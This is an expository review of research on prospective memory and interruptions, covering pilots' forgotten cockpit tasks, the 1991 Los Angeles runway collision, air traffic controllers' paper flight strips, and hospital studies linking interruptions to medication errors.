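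Incident reports can't easily fill this gap. Barshi wrote in *Insight* in September 2021 that recent reports to NASA showed an increase in checklist errors, including crews who reached the runway before discovering that their flaps were not set. Air traffic was then recovering from the pandemic, so some increase would be expected from the number of flights alone. The reports do not show whether pilots were forgetting more often.

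## What observers and incident reports found in airline cockpits

A group at NASA's Ames Research Center observed routine flights, which accident files don't cover, as part of a programme on how pilots manage several tasks at once. NASA's *Attention Management and Prospective Memory* lists other methods the programme used: analysing accident and incident reports, asking experienced pilots how they tried to prevent errors, and running laboratory experiments. The quiz with interrupted blocks of questions came from the same group.

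### Sixty ordinary flights

The observers concentrated on the Boeing 737 to learn its procedures in depth. According to Dismukes's *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, they analysed flight manuals and attended classroom training, and two of the three researchers trained as first officers in an airline's simulator. The third rode in the jumpseat, a spare seat just behind the pilots, on 60 normal flights by 36 crews from two major airlines.

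The written procedures for preparing an airliner for departure follow a fixed sequence. Each pilot sets and checks the controls in a standard order, called a flow, and the crew then read a checklist to confirm the most important items. When Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2001), in *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, compared this sequence with real departures, they found many varied events that drew pilots away from it. Flight attendants, gate agents and mechanics all need the pilots' attention while the aircraft is at the gate, and Dismukes describes interruptions there as quite frequent.

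The crews coped well, rearranging their work to fit planned tasks around unexpected ones. When the researchers asked about the disturbances later, pilots did not regard them as extraordinary, and some seemed hardly to have noticed them. Dismukes reports that the researchers saw too few memory errors to analyse.

However, sixty safe flights are too few to show that interruptions are harmless. Dismukes cites Boeing figures showing that about one flight in 1.14 million worldwide ended in deaths or the loss of the aircraft. Interruptions could multiply that risk many times without causing an accident in sixty flights.

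### What pilots reported forgetting

Failures are easier to find in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary American scheme that NASA runs. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those submitted about airline operations in 2001. They judged that 105 described a memory error, 75 of them by pilots and the rest by mechanics or controllers. The pilots had misremembered content in only one of the 75, when they recalled a clearance that belonged to another crew. The other 74 were failures of prospective memory.

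The imbalance is understandable, because airline pilots use the same facts and procedures every day and can look up much of the rest, such as the radio frequencies on their charts. The definition also adds to the imbalance, because it covers 19 reports, of the 74, in which the main problem was that a pilot forgot to keep monitoring something. Many people would call that a lapse of attention. One first officer, for example, was looking for a switch while the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. Without those 19 reports, the ratio would still be 55 to 1.

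Thirteen reports described landings without clearance. Normally the approach controller tells the crew to change to the tower's radio frequency, and the tower controller then clears them to land. In 12 of the 13 cases, the crew forgot to change frequency. Nowinski and colleagues think the crews forgot because they had to wait before changing. Approach controllers typically tell crews to change immediately, but in the reports they quote, the controller told the crew to change at a later point on the approach. They don't say how many of the 12 crews were told to wait.

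An instruction to change frequency later gives pilots a strong cue before they can act on it. When they reach the point where they should make the change, they may be too busy to notice it, and they have less practice in linking that point with a change of frequency. This fits the laboratory finding that people forget an intention more often if they have to wait even a few seconds after remembering it. Most of the crews discovered the error soon after landing, when they remembered the next routine step, changing to the ground controller's frequency, and found the radio still set to approach.

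Six other crews forgot to set or reset their altimeters. In the United States, pilots change to a standard pressure setting as they climb through 18,000 feet and return to the local setting on the way down. Only the altimeter shows directly that they have reached that height, so they have to be looking at it to notice. One crew learned of the mistake only after an onboard alert warned that another aircraft was too close.

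*The Challenges of Managing Concurrent and Deferred Tasks*, by Dismukes, Loukopoulos and Jobe, summarises an earlier analysis, from 1998, of reports in which a crew neglected one task while doing another. Monitoring made up 69% of the neglected activities, and intended actions that the crew failed to perform made up 22%. These actions included both habitual steps and ones the crew had deferred, such as finishing an interrupted checklist. Of the activities that had taken the pilots' attention, 50% were communication, 16% were head-down work such as programming the flight computer, 14% were abnormal situations, and 8% were looking for or responding to other aircraft.

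These percentages can't show that competing tasks cause most forgetting, because every report in the analysis involved a competing task. Dismukes and colleagues point out that monitoring may be prominent partly because pilots have so much of it to do. The same could be true of communication. The researchers think crews more often have enough time for everything, in principle, but become absorbed in one task and neglect another.

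### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate how often pilots forget, because they give neither the number of times pilots forgot nor the number of times they had something to remember. Pilots can report only the errors they notice, and the promise of immunity gives them more reason to report some errors than others. A controller may well notice a landing without clearance, so the pilot has a reason to report it. A pilot who forgets a switch and sets it ten seconds later has little reason to tell anyone.

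Dismukes therefore doesn't treat the 74 reports as proof that prospective errors are more common than retrospective ones. Prospective errors may instead be more consequential or easier to remember. The figures also depend on which reports researchers select. According to Dismukes and colleagues, Chou, Madhavan and Funk found errors in managing cockpit tasks in 23% of 324 accident reports and 49% of 470 incident reports. But Chou's team selected the incident reports themselves, so the 49% can't be applied to incidents in general.

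Even so, the narratives often record what the crew were doing, what changed and what they did instead. This is enough to compare the circumstances in which pilots forget.

### Five situations in which pilots forget

Dismukes and colleagues examined accidents and incidents in which a pilot forgot an intended task. For each one, they asked what else the pilot was doing, whether the task was habitual, what would normally have prompted it, and whether that prompt was present. They identified five situations in which pilots forgot intended tasks.

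*Episodic tasks* are tasks the pilot does not habitually perform at that time. Dismukes and colleagues describe a crew approaching an airport in weather barely good enough for landing, after a controller had asked them to keep their speed up. The approach controller told them to call the tower when they reached a radio beacon. The crew forgot to call and landed without clearance.

*Habitual tasks* depend on the usual cue. Dismukes describes an experienced airline captain who landed his own small aircraft with its wheels up. He normally flew alongside the runway before turning to land, and habitually lowered the wheels when he saw the runway pass under the wing. This time he flew straight in, so he never saw that cue. Nobody had interrupted him, and he hadn't postponed anything.

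Crews sometimes have to replace a habitual action with an *atypical action*. Suppose a crew always turns left to a heading of 300 degrees after leaving a certain airport, but one day a controller tells them to turn to 330. If they are busy at the turn, they may set 300 as usual without noticing.

*Interrupted tasks* are common at the gate, where a mechanic may ask a question while the pilot is halfway through the settings. The pilot may then go on to the next task without finishing them. Dismukes suspects that pilots often form no explicit intention to return to the interrupted task because interruptions are so abrupt and familiar. There may also be no conspicuous sign in the cockpit that a step is incomplete.

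*Interleaved tasks* require the pilot to keep checking one thing while doing another. Dismukes and colleagues describe a crew who received clearance to climb to 13,000 feet on a new route. The first officer began reprogramming the flight computer, missed the callout due 1,000 feet below the new altitude, and looked up when the aircraft was at 13,600 feet. The captain had switched on the autopilot shortly before and expected it to level the aircraft.

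Checking is particularly hard to keep up when it rarely reveals anything. In a simulator experiment that Dismukes cites, pilots looked outside much more often once other aircraft started appearing on possible collision courses. Within minutes of the last one, they were looking out almost as little as before.

The five situations can overlap, and one can turn into another. If a crew put off setting the flaps because of slush, a habitual task becomes an episodic one, and Dismukes notes that they may not realise how much easier the task has become to forget. Interruption is only one of the five situations, so preventing interruptions would not have helped the captain who flew straight in or a crew who turned to their usual heading.

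### Habit capture and the limits of expertise

Psychologists call it habit capture when someone means to do something unusual but does the usual thing instead. Nowinski and colleagues judged it the main factor in 14 of the 74 reports. One crew had accepted a change to their route but continued along the original airway, which they flew three or four times a week. The familiar airway prompted them to continue, with nothing in view to remind them to turn off.

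The unusual action can also be an extra step. Another crew departed early and forgot that maintenance had not signed off an item in the aircraft's logbook. To deal with it, they would have had to interrupt a routine in which each step prompts the next.

A pilot in this position has to remember a new intention just as a well-practised one comes to mind. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, who favoured a narrow definition of prospective memory, would not count habit capture as a prospective memory failure, because the person does retrieve an intention, though the wrong one. Excluding the 14 habit-capture reports and the 19 about monitoring would still leave 41 prospective failures, compared with one failure of content.

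Habits also explain why so many cockpit intentions are implicit. Dismukes remarks that it would be alarming if pilots had to start each workday by reminding themselves to lower the landing gear. But if something removes the usual cue, they may have no separate intention to recall.

A runway change can have this effect. Nowinski and colleagues quote pilots who were taxiing to runway 28 when a controller told them it had closed and sent them back to runway 24R. At 400 feet after take-off, they found the heading selector still set for runway 28. Pilots normally set it while preparing to leave the gate, where the surrounding steps act as reminders. This crew may never have consciously intended to change it.

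Nowinski and colleagues put this case among 14 in which they inferred that the pilots had formed the intention poorly. The inference is plausible but hard to check, because the researchers had only a short narrative and couldn't question the pilots. They could question the participants in their diary study of everyday intentions. Dismukes reports that these participants had planned a specific cue in 22 cases, came across it in only 14, and remembered what they had to do in 8 of those 14. Cues they had not planned accounted for 51% of all successful reminders. The sample is tiny and concerns matters such as shopping, but it suggests that choosing a cue is not enough to ensure that people remember.

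One pilot in the incident reports tried to create a cue. The pilot turned on two pumps to use up about 800 pounds of fuel from the centre tank and started a clock to time them. A discussion followed about how high the aircraft could safely fly in turbulence, and when the pilot looked up, the tank had just reached zero. The clock was linked to the pumps, but it had no alarm to attract attention at the right moment.

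These cases suggest why expertise protects pilots less well against forgetting to act. Practice ties each action more closely to its usual cue, which helps only while the routine stays the same. Dismukes adds that after thousands of successes, pilots may lose the sense that a missed step is dangerous, even though they know it could be fatal.

Expertise may still protect pilots against omissions. The reports contain only the exceptions to the enormous number of habitual steps that pilots complete correctly, and they include no comparison with less experienced pilots in the same situations.

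### How crews use checklists and monitor each other

Checklists and monitoring are supposed to catch steps that pilots forget. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) investigated how crews carry out both on normal flights. Berman, an airline pilot, observed another 60 flights in six types of aircraft at three airlines, although only two were at one of the airlines. He tried to record every departure from written procedure, even trivial or sensible ones, so the study counts "deviations" rather than errors.

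| What the deviation involved | Observed | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft and coordinating with others | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Crews made an average of 15 deviations per flight, with a range from 1 to 38, but Dismukes and Berman estimate that they deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. At one airline, for example, the checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and pilots could deviate on each in several ways.

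Some safeguards were much less reliable. The monitoring pilot, who is not flying, must announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Monitoring pilots omitted this call or made it late about a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime. The call is meant to be independent of the chime, which may not sound if the crew set the automation incorrectly.

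Pilots also made checklists less effective in ways that had little to do with forgetting. On 48 occasions they skipped the flow and used the checklist as a list of things to do, which risked missing any step that wasn't on it. In 17 cases they recited the checklist from memory. In 43, they answered without looking, answered before looking, or said that an item was correctly set when it was not.

In another 42 cases, pilots left out an item, gave an incomplete or wrongly worded response, or did not announce that the checklist was complete. Sometimes they had put off an item and forgotten it, and sometimes they were interrupted partway through the checklist. But Dismukes and Berman report that in many cases pilots omitted an item without any external disruption that Berman could see. His observations are useful evidence because, unlike an accident investigator, he was watching before anyone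 knew a step would be missed. Pilots' own thoughts, which an observer can't see, may still have caused some of the omissions.

One airline had built an interruption into its approach checklist, which required the crew to stop partway through and wait for the right moment to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The airline corrected this during the study.

Some types of deviation were corrected far more often than others. Pilots failed to call for a checklist 13 times, and the other pilot suggested it 10 of those times. Pilots omitted verifications, such as cross-checking the other pilot's altimeter, 113 times, and only one of these omissions was corrected. A pilot waiting for a checklist has a reason to ask about it, but a missing check usually has no visible effect. One first officer who should have called for a checklist at 18,000 feet did not remember until 10,000 feet, several minutes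 later.

Pilots may notice a deviation without challenging it, so the overall figure of 18% doesn't measure how often they notice one. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots most often said they hadn't challenged an error because it was too minor. Rank may also matter. When the other pilot was flying, captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations, while first officers caught 12.1% of captains' deviations. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to mention them.

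Other researchers have reported higher correction rates, 36% in a set of airline audits and 63% in a simulator. The rates differ at least partly because some observers counted more than others. The auditors recorded 1.84 errors per flight, compared with Berman's 15 deviations, and pilots have little reason to correct trivial deviations.

Pilots in their first year in their position and aircraft type made about as many deviations as other pilots. This is only a weak test of whether expertise helps, because these airlines hired only pilots with substantial experience. Familiarity with the other pilot may matter more. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews, a statistically significant difference.

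Dismukes and Berman could not check the reliability of the counts because Berman was the only observer. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he recorded more checklist and operating deviations in the aircraft he knew best. He was busiest taking notes when the crews were busiest, so he probably missed some deviations when they were most likely to forget something.

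The researchers also traced the outcome of each deviation on 31 of the flights. Of 518 deviations, 460 (89%) had no discernible effect except to weaken a safeguard, usually because the automation or another check worked as intended. Another 44 left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as with a system set wrongly, which the crew had to detect and correct.

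## Paper flight strips as reminders in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also have many unfinished tasks at once, such as a request they can't grant yet or a climb they mean to allow once another aircraft has passed. For decades they have kept track of these tasks with a paper flight strip for each aircraft. The strip is a form of external memory, an object that holds information so that a person doesn't have to remember it. Engineers have repeatedly tried to replace it, and researchers disagree about how much controllers would lose without it.

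### What a strip holds

*Is Paper Safer?*, by the computer scientist Mackay, reports on four months with a team at Athis-Mons, near Paris, who controlled aircraft en route between airports, and on visits to seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. One paper strip was for Air France flight 540 from Bordeaux to Paris. Its printed part gave the flight number, aircraft type, speed, requested altitude, the radio beacons on the route and the expected time at each.

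Controllers had added the rest by hand. They had circled the code for Orly airport to pick out a flight that would soon descend to land there. A new altitude with a downward arrow meant the aircraft was descending from 31,000 to 25,000 feet, and an underline meant the pilot had agreed. A "V" over one beacon meant the pilot could fly straight to it.

The strips sit in holders that slide up and down in columns beside the radar screen. When two aircraft may come too close, controllers put their strips next to each other in the rack. They sometimes keep a strip in their hand as a reminder to deal with it next. They also offset strips, pushing them to the left or right so that they stick out of the column. A 1992 survey for the FAA found that controllers' three most common memory aids were arranging strips, offsetting them and writing on them.

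### How a displaced strip brings back an intention

If a pilot asks to descend while another aircraft is in the way, the controller can write the request on the strip, push the strip sideways and turn to other traffic. Controllers at Athis-Mons habitually checked each aircraft on the radar and then on its strip, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. A controller with this habit would see the strip sticking out on the next check, know that something about the flight was unfinished, and read the handwritten request for the details.

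If the other aircraft is still in the way, the controller leaves the strip where it is and comes across it again on the next round. Once the way is clear, the controller grants the request, writes down the new altitude and pushes the strip back into line.

The controller therefore only has to keep up a familiar routine and notice what is out of place, rather than remember the request unprompted. But the strip works as a cue only if the controller looks at the rack in time. It makes no sound, so it may not help a controller absorbed in a single problem. The controller also has to move the strip out of line before turning to something else. Once the request has been dealt with, the controller has to straighten the strip, because a rack full of old reminders would make new ones hard to notice.

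### The Los Angeles collision

The controller in the 1991 runway collision at Los Angeles had a strip for the aircraft she forgot, Skywest flight 5569, a small twin-engined Metroliner. The times below come from the NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:03:38 | The Skywest crew ask to take off from an intersection partway along the runway. The controller tells them to wait beside it. |
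| 18:04:11 | She makes the first of four attempts in 41 seconds to clear Wings West 5006 to cross the same runway. Its crew have left her frequency by mistake. |
| 18:04:33 | USAir 1493 calls on its approach. She does not reply. |
| 18:04:44 | She tells Skywest to move onto the runway and wait while other traffic crosses. |
| 18:05:16 | Wings West 5006 is back on the frequency. She clears it to cross and mentions that traffic will hold in position on the runway. |
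| 18:05:53 | She clears USAir to land on the runway where Skywest is waiting. |
| 18:06:08 | Wings West 5072, another Metroliner, reports that it is ready for take-off. She has no strip for it, and a search begins. |
| 18:07 | USAir lands and hits the Skywest aircraft. |

The controller gave the landing clearance only 37 seconds after the last sign that she remembered the Skywest aircraft. The NTSB concluded that she became preoccupied with Wings West 5006 and forgot that Skywest was on the runway. She then saw Wings West 5072 on a taxiway and mistook it for Skywest. Her Skywest strip seemed to match the aircraft she saw, so she had no reason to suspect a mistake. The strip for Wings West 5072 might have alerted her, but another controller had misfiled it.

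The NTSB also blames the search for this strip. The search took her attention off the runway during the last minute, when she might still have noticed the Skywest aircraft, but it can't have caused the landing clearance, which she had given 15 seconds before the search began.

It is not clear how busy she was. She had seven aircraft on her frequency and was also responsible for helicopters, but she described the workload as light to moderate. The NTSB calls it normal in one passage but calls her combined duties abnormally burdensome in another. Six weeks earlier, a supervisor had noted that she lost awareness of the separation between aircraft and used a wrong call sign. The supervisor discussed this with her but arranged no further training.

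She also had little chance of noticing the aircraft by eye. It was dark, lights on a terminal building caused glare, and the aircraft's own lights blended with those of the runway. The ground radar display at her position was out of service, but the NTSB thought a working display would probably not have prevented the collision, because a controller who had forgotten the aircraft had no reason to check that spot.

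After a colleague took over her position, the controller went back to the tower of her own accord, asked others to find the Skywest flight, and told her supervisor she believed USAir had hit it. This supports Dismukes and Nowinski's view that she lacked only a prompt.

### What the strip could have shown

National procedures required the ground controller, who directs aircraft on the taxiways, to obtain each strip and pass it to the runway controller. If an aircraft was going to take off from an unusual point, the ground controller had to write that point on the strip. To save ground controllers work, managers at Los Angeles had strips sent straight to the runway controller, who had to learn about intersection departures by radio. The runway controller testified that she had not heard the Skywest crew say which intersection they would depart from.

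The NTSB believed that the national procedures could have prevented the accident, and it included the managers' failure to provide comparable safeguards in the probable cause. A ground controller would probably have noticed the missing strip for Wings West 5072 before its crew reached the runway. An intersection number on the Skywest strip might also have shown the runway controller that she was looking at the wrong Metroliner.

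It is less certain that the number would have reminded her of Skywest in the first place, since at 18:05:16 she already knew that an aircraft was waiting on the runway. An ordinary strip looks the same whether the aircraft is beside the runway or on it, unless the controller moves or marks the strip when the aircraft moves.

In the towers that Mackay visited, controllers passed each strip from one working position to the next as the aircraft taxied and took off. A similar arrangement could protect an occupied runway. The controller would put the strip for any aircraft on the runway in a reserved place and check that place before every landing clearance. A strip there would mean that the runway was not clear. The controller would still have to remember to move the strip, but would do so while thinking about that aircraft, before turning to another.

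The authorities looked mainly for remedies that depended less on memory. From 16 February 1991, the FAA prohibited controllers from having aircraft wait on a runway at an intersection between sunset and sunrise, or whenever they couldn't see the intersection from the tower. Controllers would no longer have to remember an aircraft in the position Skywest had been in. The NTSB also recommended separate runways for arrivals and departures at Los Angeles, and it wanted towers to use assistant controllers more, to watch and listen alongside the controller.

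The FAA was also testing the Airport Movement Area Safety System, which was designed to combine ground radar with data on approaching aircraft and warn controllers of a possible collision. But the system had technical problems, and the NTSB did not expect this kind of automation to help until the late 1990s or later.

### The case for handling strips

V. David Hopkin, a British specialist in human factors, warned in the late 1980s that controllers might remember less if a computer managed the strips for them. He argued that controllers who offset a strip on their own initiative more easily recall why. Laboratory research supports the general idea, since people remember information they generate and actions they take better than those they only observe.

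Mackay made a similar argument from observation. When controllers take a new strip from the printer and put it in a holder, they have to notice the new flight. Most controllers who took over a position touched every strip and rearranged some of them. Mackay thought the rearranging mattered more than the final layout.

Strips also helped controllers remind each other. A planning controller would keep a new strip out of a colleague's sight if it didn't matter yet, and move it to the edge of the colleague's view if it needed attention soon. If it was urgent, the planning controller put it on top of the rack. The colleague could finish a radio call before dealing with it. Two controllers could also write on different strips at the same time, each aware of what the other was doing.

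However, a few senior controllers wrote very little. Controllers in general kept touching the strips in all conditions but wrote more in moderate traffic than under stress, so they apparently used written reminders less when they were busiest. Strips could also go missing. One student, too busy to deal with a new strip, stuffed it in a pocket and then couldn't find it. In a tower where controllers threw strips to each other, one fell and the receiving controller did not notice at once.

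Mackay's detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work are good evidence of how controllers use strips, but they do not show how many tasks the controllers would have forgotten without the strips.

### Experiments that restricted or removed strips

Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested how restricting flight strips affected 20 instructors at the FAA's academy, all qualified controllers. Ten used strips as usual. The other ten could not touch or write on their strips, which showed only 4 of the normal 31 items of information and were in holders that the researchers had glued together.

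Each instructor controlled simulated traffic in two sessions of about 30 minutes. In the second, three pilots made requests, such as for a lower altitude, before entering the instructor's airspace. The instructor had to tell each pilot to stand by and then remember the request when the aircraft arrived.

The group with restricted strips granted significantly more of these requests and tended to grant them sooner, though the difference in timing was not statistically significant. Partway through, both groups were asked to draw the routes they expected aircraft to take. The restricted group had foreseen 80% of the turns they later ordered, compared with 52% for the other group. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they recalled the positions of aircraft or how quickly they answered the telephone.

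At the end of the first session, however, an expert judged that the restricted group had, on average, about one more route change still to make than the group with normal strips. Vortac and colleagues took this warning seriously because even a small loss can matter in air traffic control, and because they could easily have missed other losses with groups of only ten. They suggest that the restricted group had more time to think ahead because they weren't writing on or arranging strips. But if that group had more attention to spare, they should have answered the telephone faster, and they did not.

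Albright, Truitt and colleagues then removed the strips altogether in *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (1996). Twenty working controllers at the FAA's Atlanta centre each handled two 25-minute simulations of a high-altitude sector they knew, one with strips and one with only a notepad.

| Average per session | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
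| Flight plans called up on the computer | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time taken to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Requests ignored | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in ignored requests was not. An expert's ratings of performance and the controllers' ratings of their workload also showed no reliable difference. Eleven of the 20 controllers preferred working without strips, many because they found strips cumbersome. Several thought they had spent less time watching the radar without strips, although they had spent more.

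### Whether the experiments tested long delays

Wilson and colleagues found more forgetting after longer delays in simulated air traffic control, and they note that controllers often describe long-delayed tasks as the easiest to forget. If strips help memory, they should help most with these tasks.

The Atlanta experiment didn't test this. Albright and colleagues point out that their controllers could grant requests immediately, whereas the academy instructors had to wait. The extra 11 seconds probably reflect the time it took to look up a flight plan instead of glancing at a strip. The controllers also had a notepad, which most used to write down details such as headings and speeds, so they still had a form of external memory.

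The academy experiment tested deferred intentions, but only three per person, all within half an hour. The arrival of the aircraft was also a good cue, because the instructor had to attend to it anyway. The instructors with restricted strips may have done well because they didn't need a reminder from the rack. At Los Angeles the waiting aircraft did nothing to attract attention, and an external reminder should be most valuable in such cases.

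Vortac and colleagues compared two whole ways of working, one with all the benefits and chores of strips and one with almost none of them. They do not report whether the instructors with normal strips offset or marked them when a pilot made an early request. If an instructor did neither, the strips gave no special reminder of the request. The result is good evidence that routine work on strips can take more attention than it saves, but it doesn't show whether a strip that a controller has deliberately offset is a good reminder.

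Francis Durso, one of the psychologists who published under the name Vortac, went on to study strips in real operations with Batsakes and other colleagues. *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?* drew on about 220 hours of observation at five American en route centres. Controllers thought the most frequent and important marks helped them store information outside their heads and communicate with others. This agrees with Hopkin and Mackay about what controllers value, but these are perceived benefits, and such perceptions can be wrong, as the Atlanta controllers' were about their own radar watching.

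### Electronic strips

An electronic strip can easily reproduce the printed information, but it is harder to reproduce what controllers do with the paper. Under the American plans that Vortac and colleagues describe, a computer would have put new flights in place automatically, and controllers would have entered changes by keyboard. A heavily marked paper strip is easy to spot among the others and shows the history of the flight. The electronic display would have lost both properties, because it would have given all entries a standard appearance and kept only the last previous value of each item.

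When a computer sorts the strips automatically, controllers can't leave one in an unusual position as a reminder that something is unfinished. When Mackay visited the control centre at Maastricht in the 1990s, some simple sectors had strips on a screen instead of on paper. In two days, the only person seen using them was a student taking a qualification test. Controllers explained that the strips arranged themselves, "making them useless".

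Every controller at Maastricht still kept a paper pad and wrote notes by hand. One said she didn't always reread her notes, but that writing them helped her remember what she had decided. At the Amsterdam approach centre, about 80% of a batch of some 50 used strips had writing on them, although Mackay's host said that controllers never wrote on strips any more. There were also sticky notes on the radar.

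Maastricht was an easy test for working without paper strips because aircraft stayed in a sector for only 2 to 5 minutes, compared with 25 minutes or more in Paris. Controllers could mostly react to what they saw and seldom had to plan far ahead. A display that is adequate there might not be where controllers have to remember requests for longer. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) likewise found in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic* that some uses of strips varied with the altitude of the sector, the number of staff and the way a team worked together.

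In *Reinventing the Familiar*, Mackay, Fayard and colleagues (1998) proposed keeping paper strips and connecting them to the computer, which they argued would be simpler than replacing them. Controllers could keep writing on the strips and moving them around, while the computer received information that had previously existed only in handwriting. The team spent a year developing ideas and prototypes with controllers.

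Paper has lasted longer than its critics expected. *Real-Time Use of Paper in Air Traffic Control Towers* (2008) describes how controllers at ten American towers were still using it. Domogala reported in *Back to the Future* (2024) that a company was selling paper strips and plastic holders at an air traffic control exhibition in Geneva, among stands for the latest digital tools.

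## Whether interruptions harm real work

The experiments and accidents described so far show how an interruption can lead someone to skip a step or forget a task, but not how often this happens in ordinary work or whether workplaces would be safer with fewer interruptions. Most of the research on those questions comes from hospitals, and much of it concerns nurses giving drugs. Nurses do this many times a shift and are often interrupted, and an observer can compare each dose with the doctor's order.

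Researchers disagree about whether interruptions harm real work. Some believe that interruptions cause errors and that hospitals should reduce them. Others think the average effect is small or unproven, because people compensate. Still others think many interruptions bring information somebody needs or prevent a worse error.

### Evidence that interruptions lead to errors

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010), a study of 98 nurses giving 4,271 doses to 720 patients on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals. The researchers counted procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, separately from clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. Each interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures and 12.7% more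 clinical errors.

Nurses made a clinical error in 25.3% of uninterrupted doses and 38.9% of doses interrupted three times. Procedural failures occurred in 69.6% and 84.6% of these doses, respectively. The estimated risk of a major error doubled from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors.

If interruptions cause errors, the error rate should rise with the number of interruptions. But clinical errors rose less steadily than these figures suggest. More than half of all doses were interrupted, yet the clinical error rate across all doses was 25.0%, slightly below the rate for uninterrupted doses. Doses with one or two interruptions must therefore have had about the same clinical error rate as uninterrupted doses, or a slightly lower one. The increase appears in the small group of doses with three or more interruptions, and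 in the researchers' statistical model.

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues later shadowed 36 emergency doctors for 120 hours (*Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions*, 2018). The doctors had 7.9 interruptions an hour overall and 9.4 while prescribing. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records checked 239 drug orders written by 28 of the doctors. Clinical errors were 2.82 times as frequent when someone had interrupted the prescribing (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49). Procedural errors, such as unapproved abbreviations, were hardly more frequent (1.08 times, 0.77 to 1.51). The researchers suggest that choosing the right drug and dose takes more thought than writing the order in the correct form, so an interruption disrupts it more.

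That explanation is reasonable, but the pharmacists found only 27 clinical errors, which were used to estimate the effects of several possible influences. The most junior doctors were estimated to make clinical errors 56 times as often as consultants, with a confidence interval from 4 to 761. Estimates this imprecise are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. The pharmacists also rated 196 of the 208 total errors as insignificant or minor, and none as worse than moderate.

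Neither study recorded whether people returned to their interrupted tasks. Westbrook, Coiera and colleagues did record this in an earlier study, *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* (2010), which covered about 210 hours with 40 emergency doctors. The doctors did not return to 18.5% of their interrupted tasks, though, as with the office workers, they had not necessarily forgotten all of them.

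Emergency doctors also seem to make little use of the interruption lag. *Emergency Physician Use of Cognitive Strategies to Manage Interruptions* reports that 18 physicians in three departments had 12.5 interruptions an hour and turned to the new task immediately about three-quarters of the time. In the laboratory, even a short pause before leaving a task helped people to resume it.

Experimenters in a simulator can see what would have happened without an interruption, which observers on a ward can't. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where actors interrupted nurses with calls and requests. Significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted than when left alone.

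The researchers then designed aids for particular tasks and tested them while nurses were still being interrupted. The number of nurses who made errors checking the volume in a syringe fell from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19, and the number who made errors programming a portable pump fell from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19. Because so many nurses made errors even with the aids, the simulation can't show how often such errors happen on a ward, but it is still good evidence that interruptions can cause them.

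### Reasons to doubt the size of the harm

In *How do interruptions affect clinician performance in healthcare?*, Sanderson and Grundgeiger (2014) call the findings inconclusive and the evidence that interruptions cause errors tenuous. They point out that the 2010 ward study found a statistical association but did not explain how interruptions might have caused the errors.

*Traditions of research into interruptions in healthcare* (McCurdie, Sanderson and Aitken, 2017) divides the research into epidemiology, quality improvement, applied cognitive psychology and cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and equipment work together. In *Interruptions in Health Care*, Sanderson, McCurdie and Grundgeiger (2019) judged each tradition by the Bradford Hill criteria, a set of tests for whether an association is likely to be causal. They found that epidemiologists and psychologists had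 examined fairly directly whether interruptions cause harm, but quality improvement researchers had assumed the answer. Sanderson and colleagues want more research into why interruptions usually do not lead to harm.

A large French study found no link between interruptions and medication errors. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) observed 8,472 doses in four hospitals for *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*. From their counts, the error rate works out at 6.8% for interrupted doses and 6.2% for the rest.

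One possible reason is that clinicians manage interruptions well, as most airline crews do. Sanderson and Grundgeiger describe an eye-tracking study in which Grundgeiger and colleagues tried to explain how long intensive care nurses took to resume an interrupted task. The nurses took longer after long interruptions and after those that moved them to a different working context. But the researchers could analyse only about half the interruptions this way, because the nurses' ways of handling several tasks often left no resumption lag to measure.

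Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people can more than make up the time they lose in resuming. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering emails after a holiday. Each answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor asked about personnel during one set and about something else during the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

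| Average | No interruptions | Questions about personnel | Questions about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors in the emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

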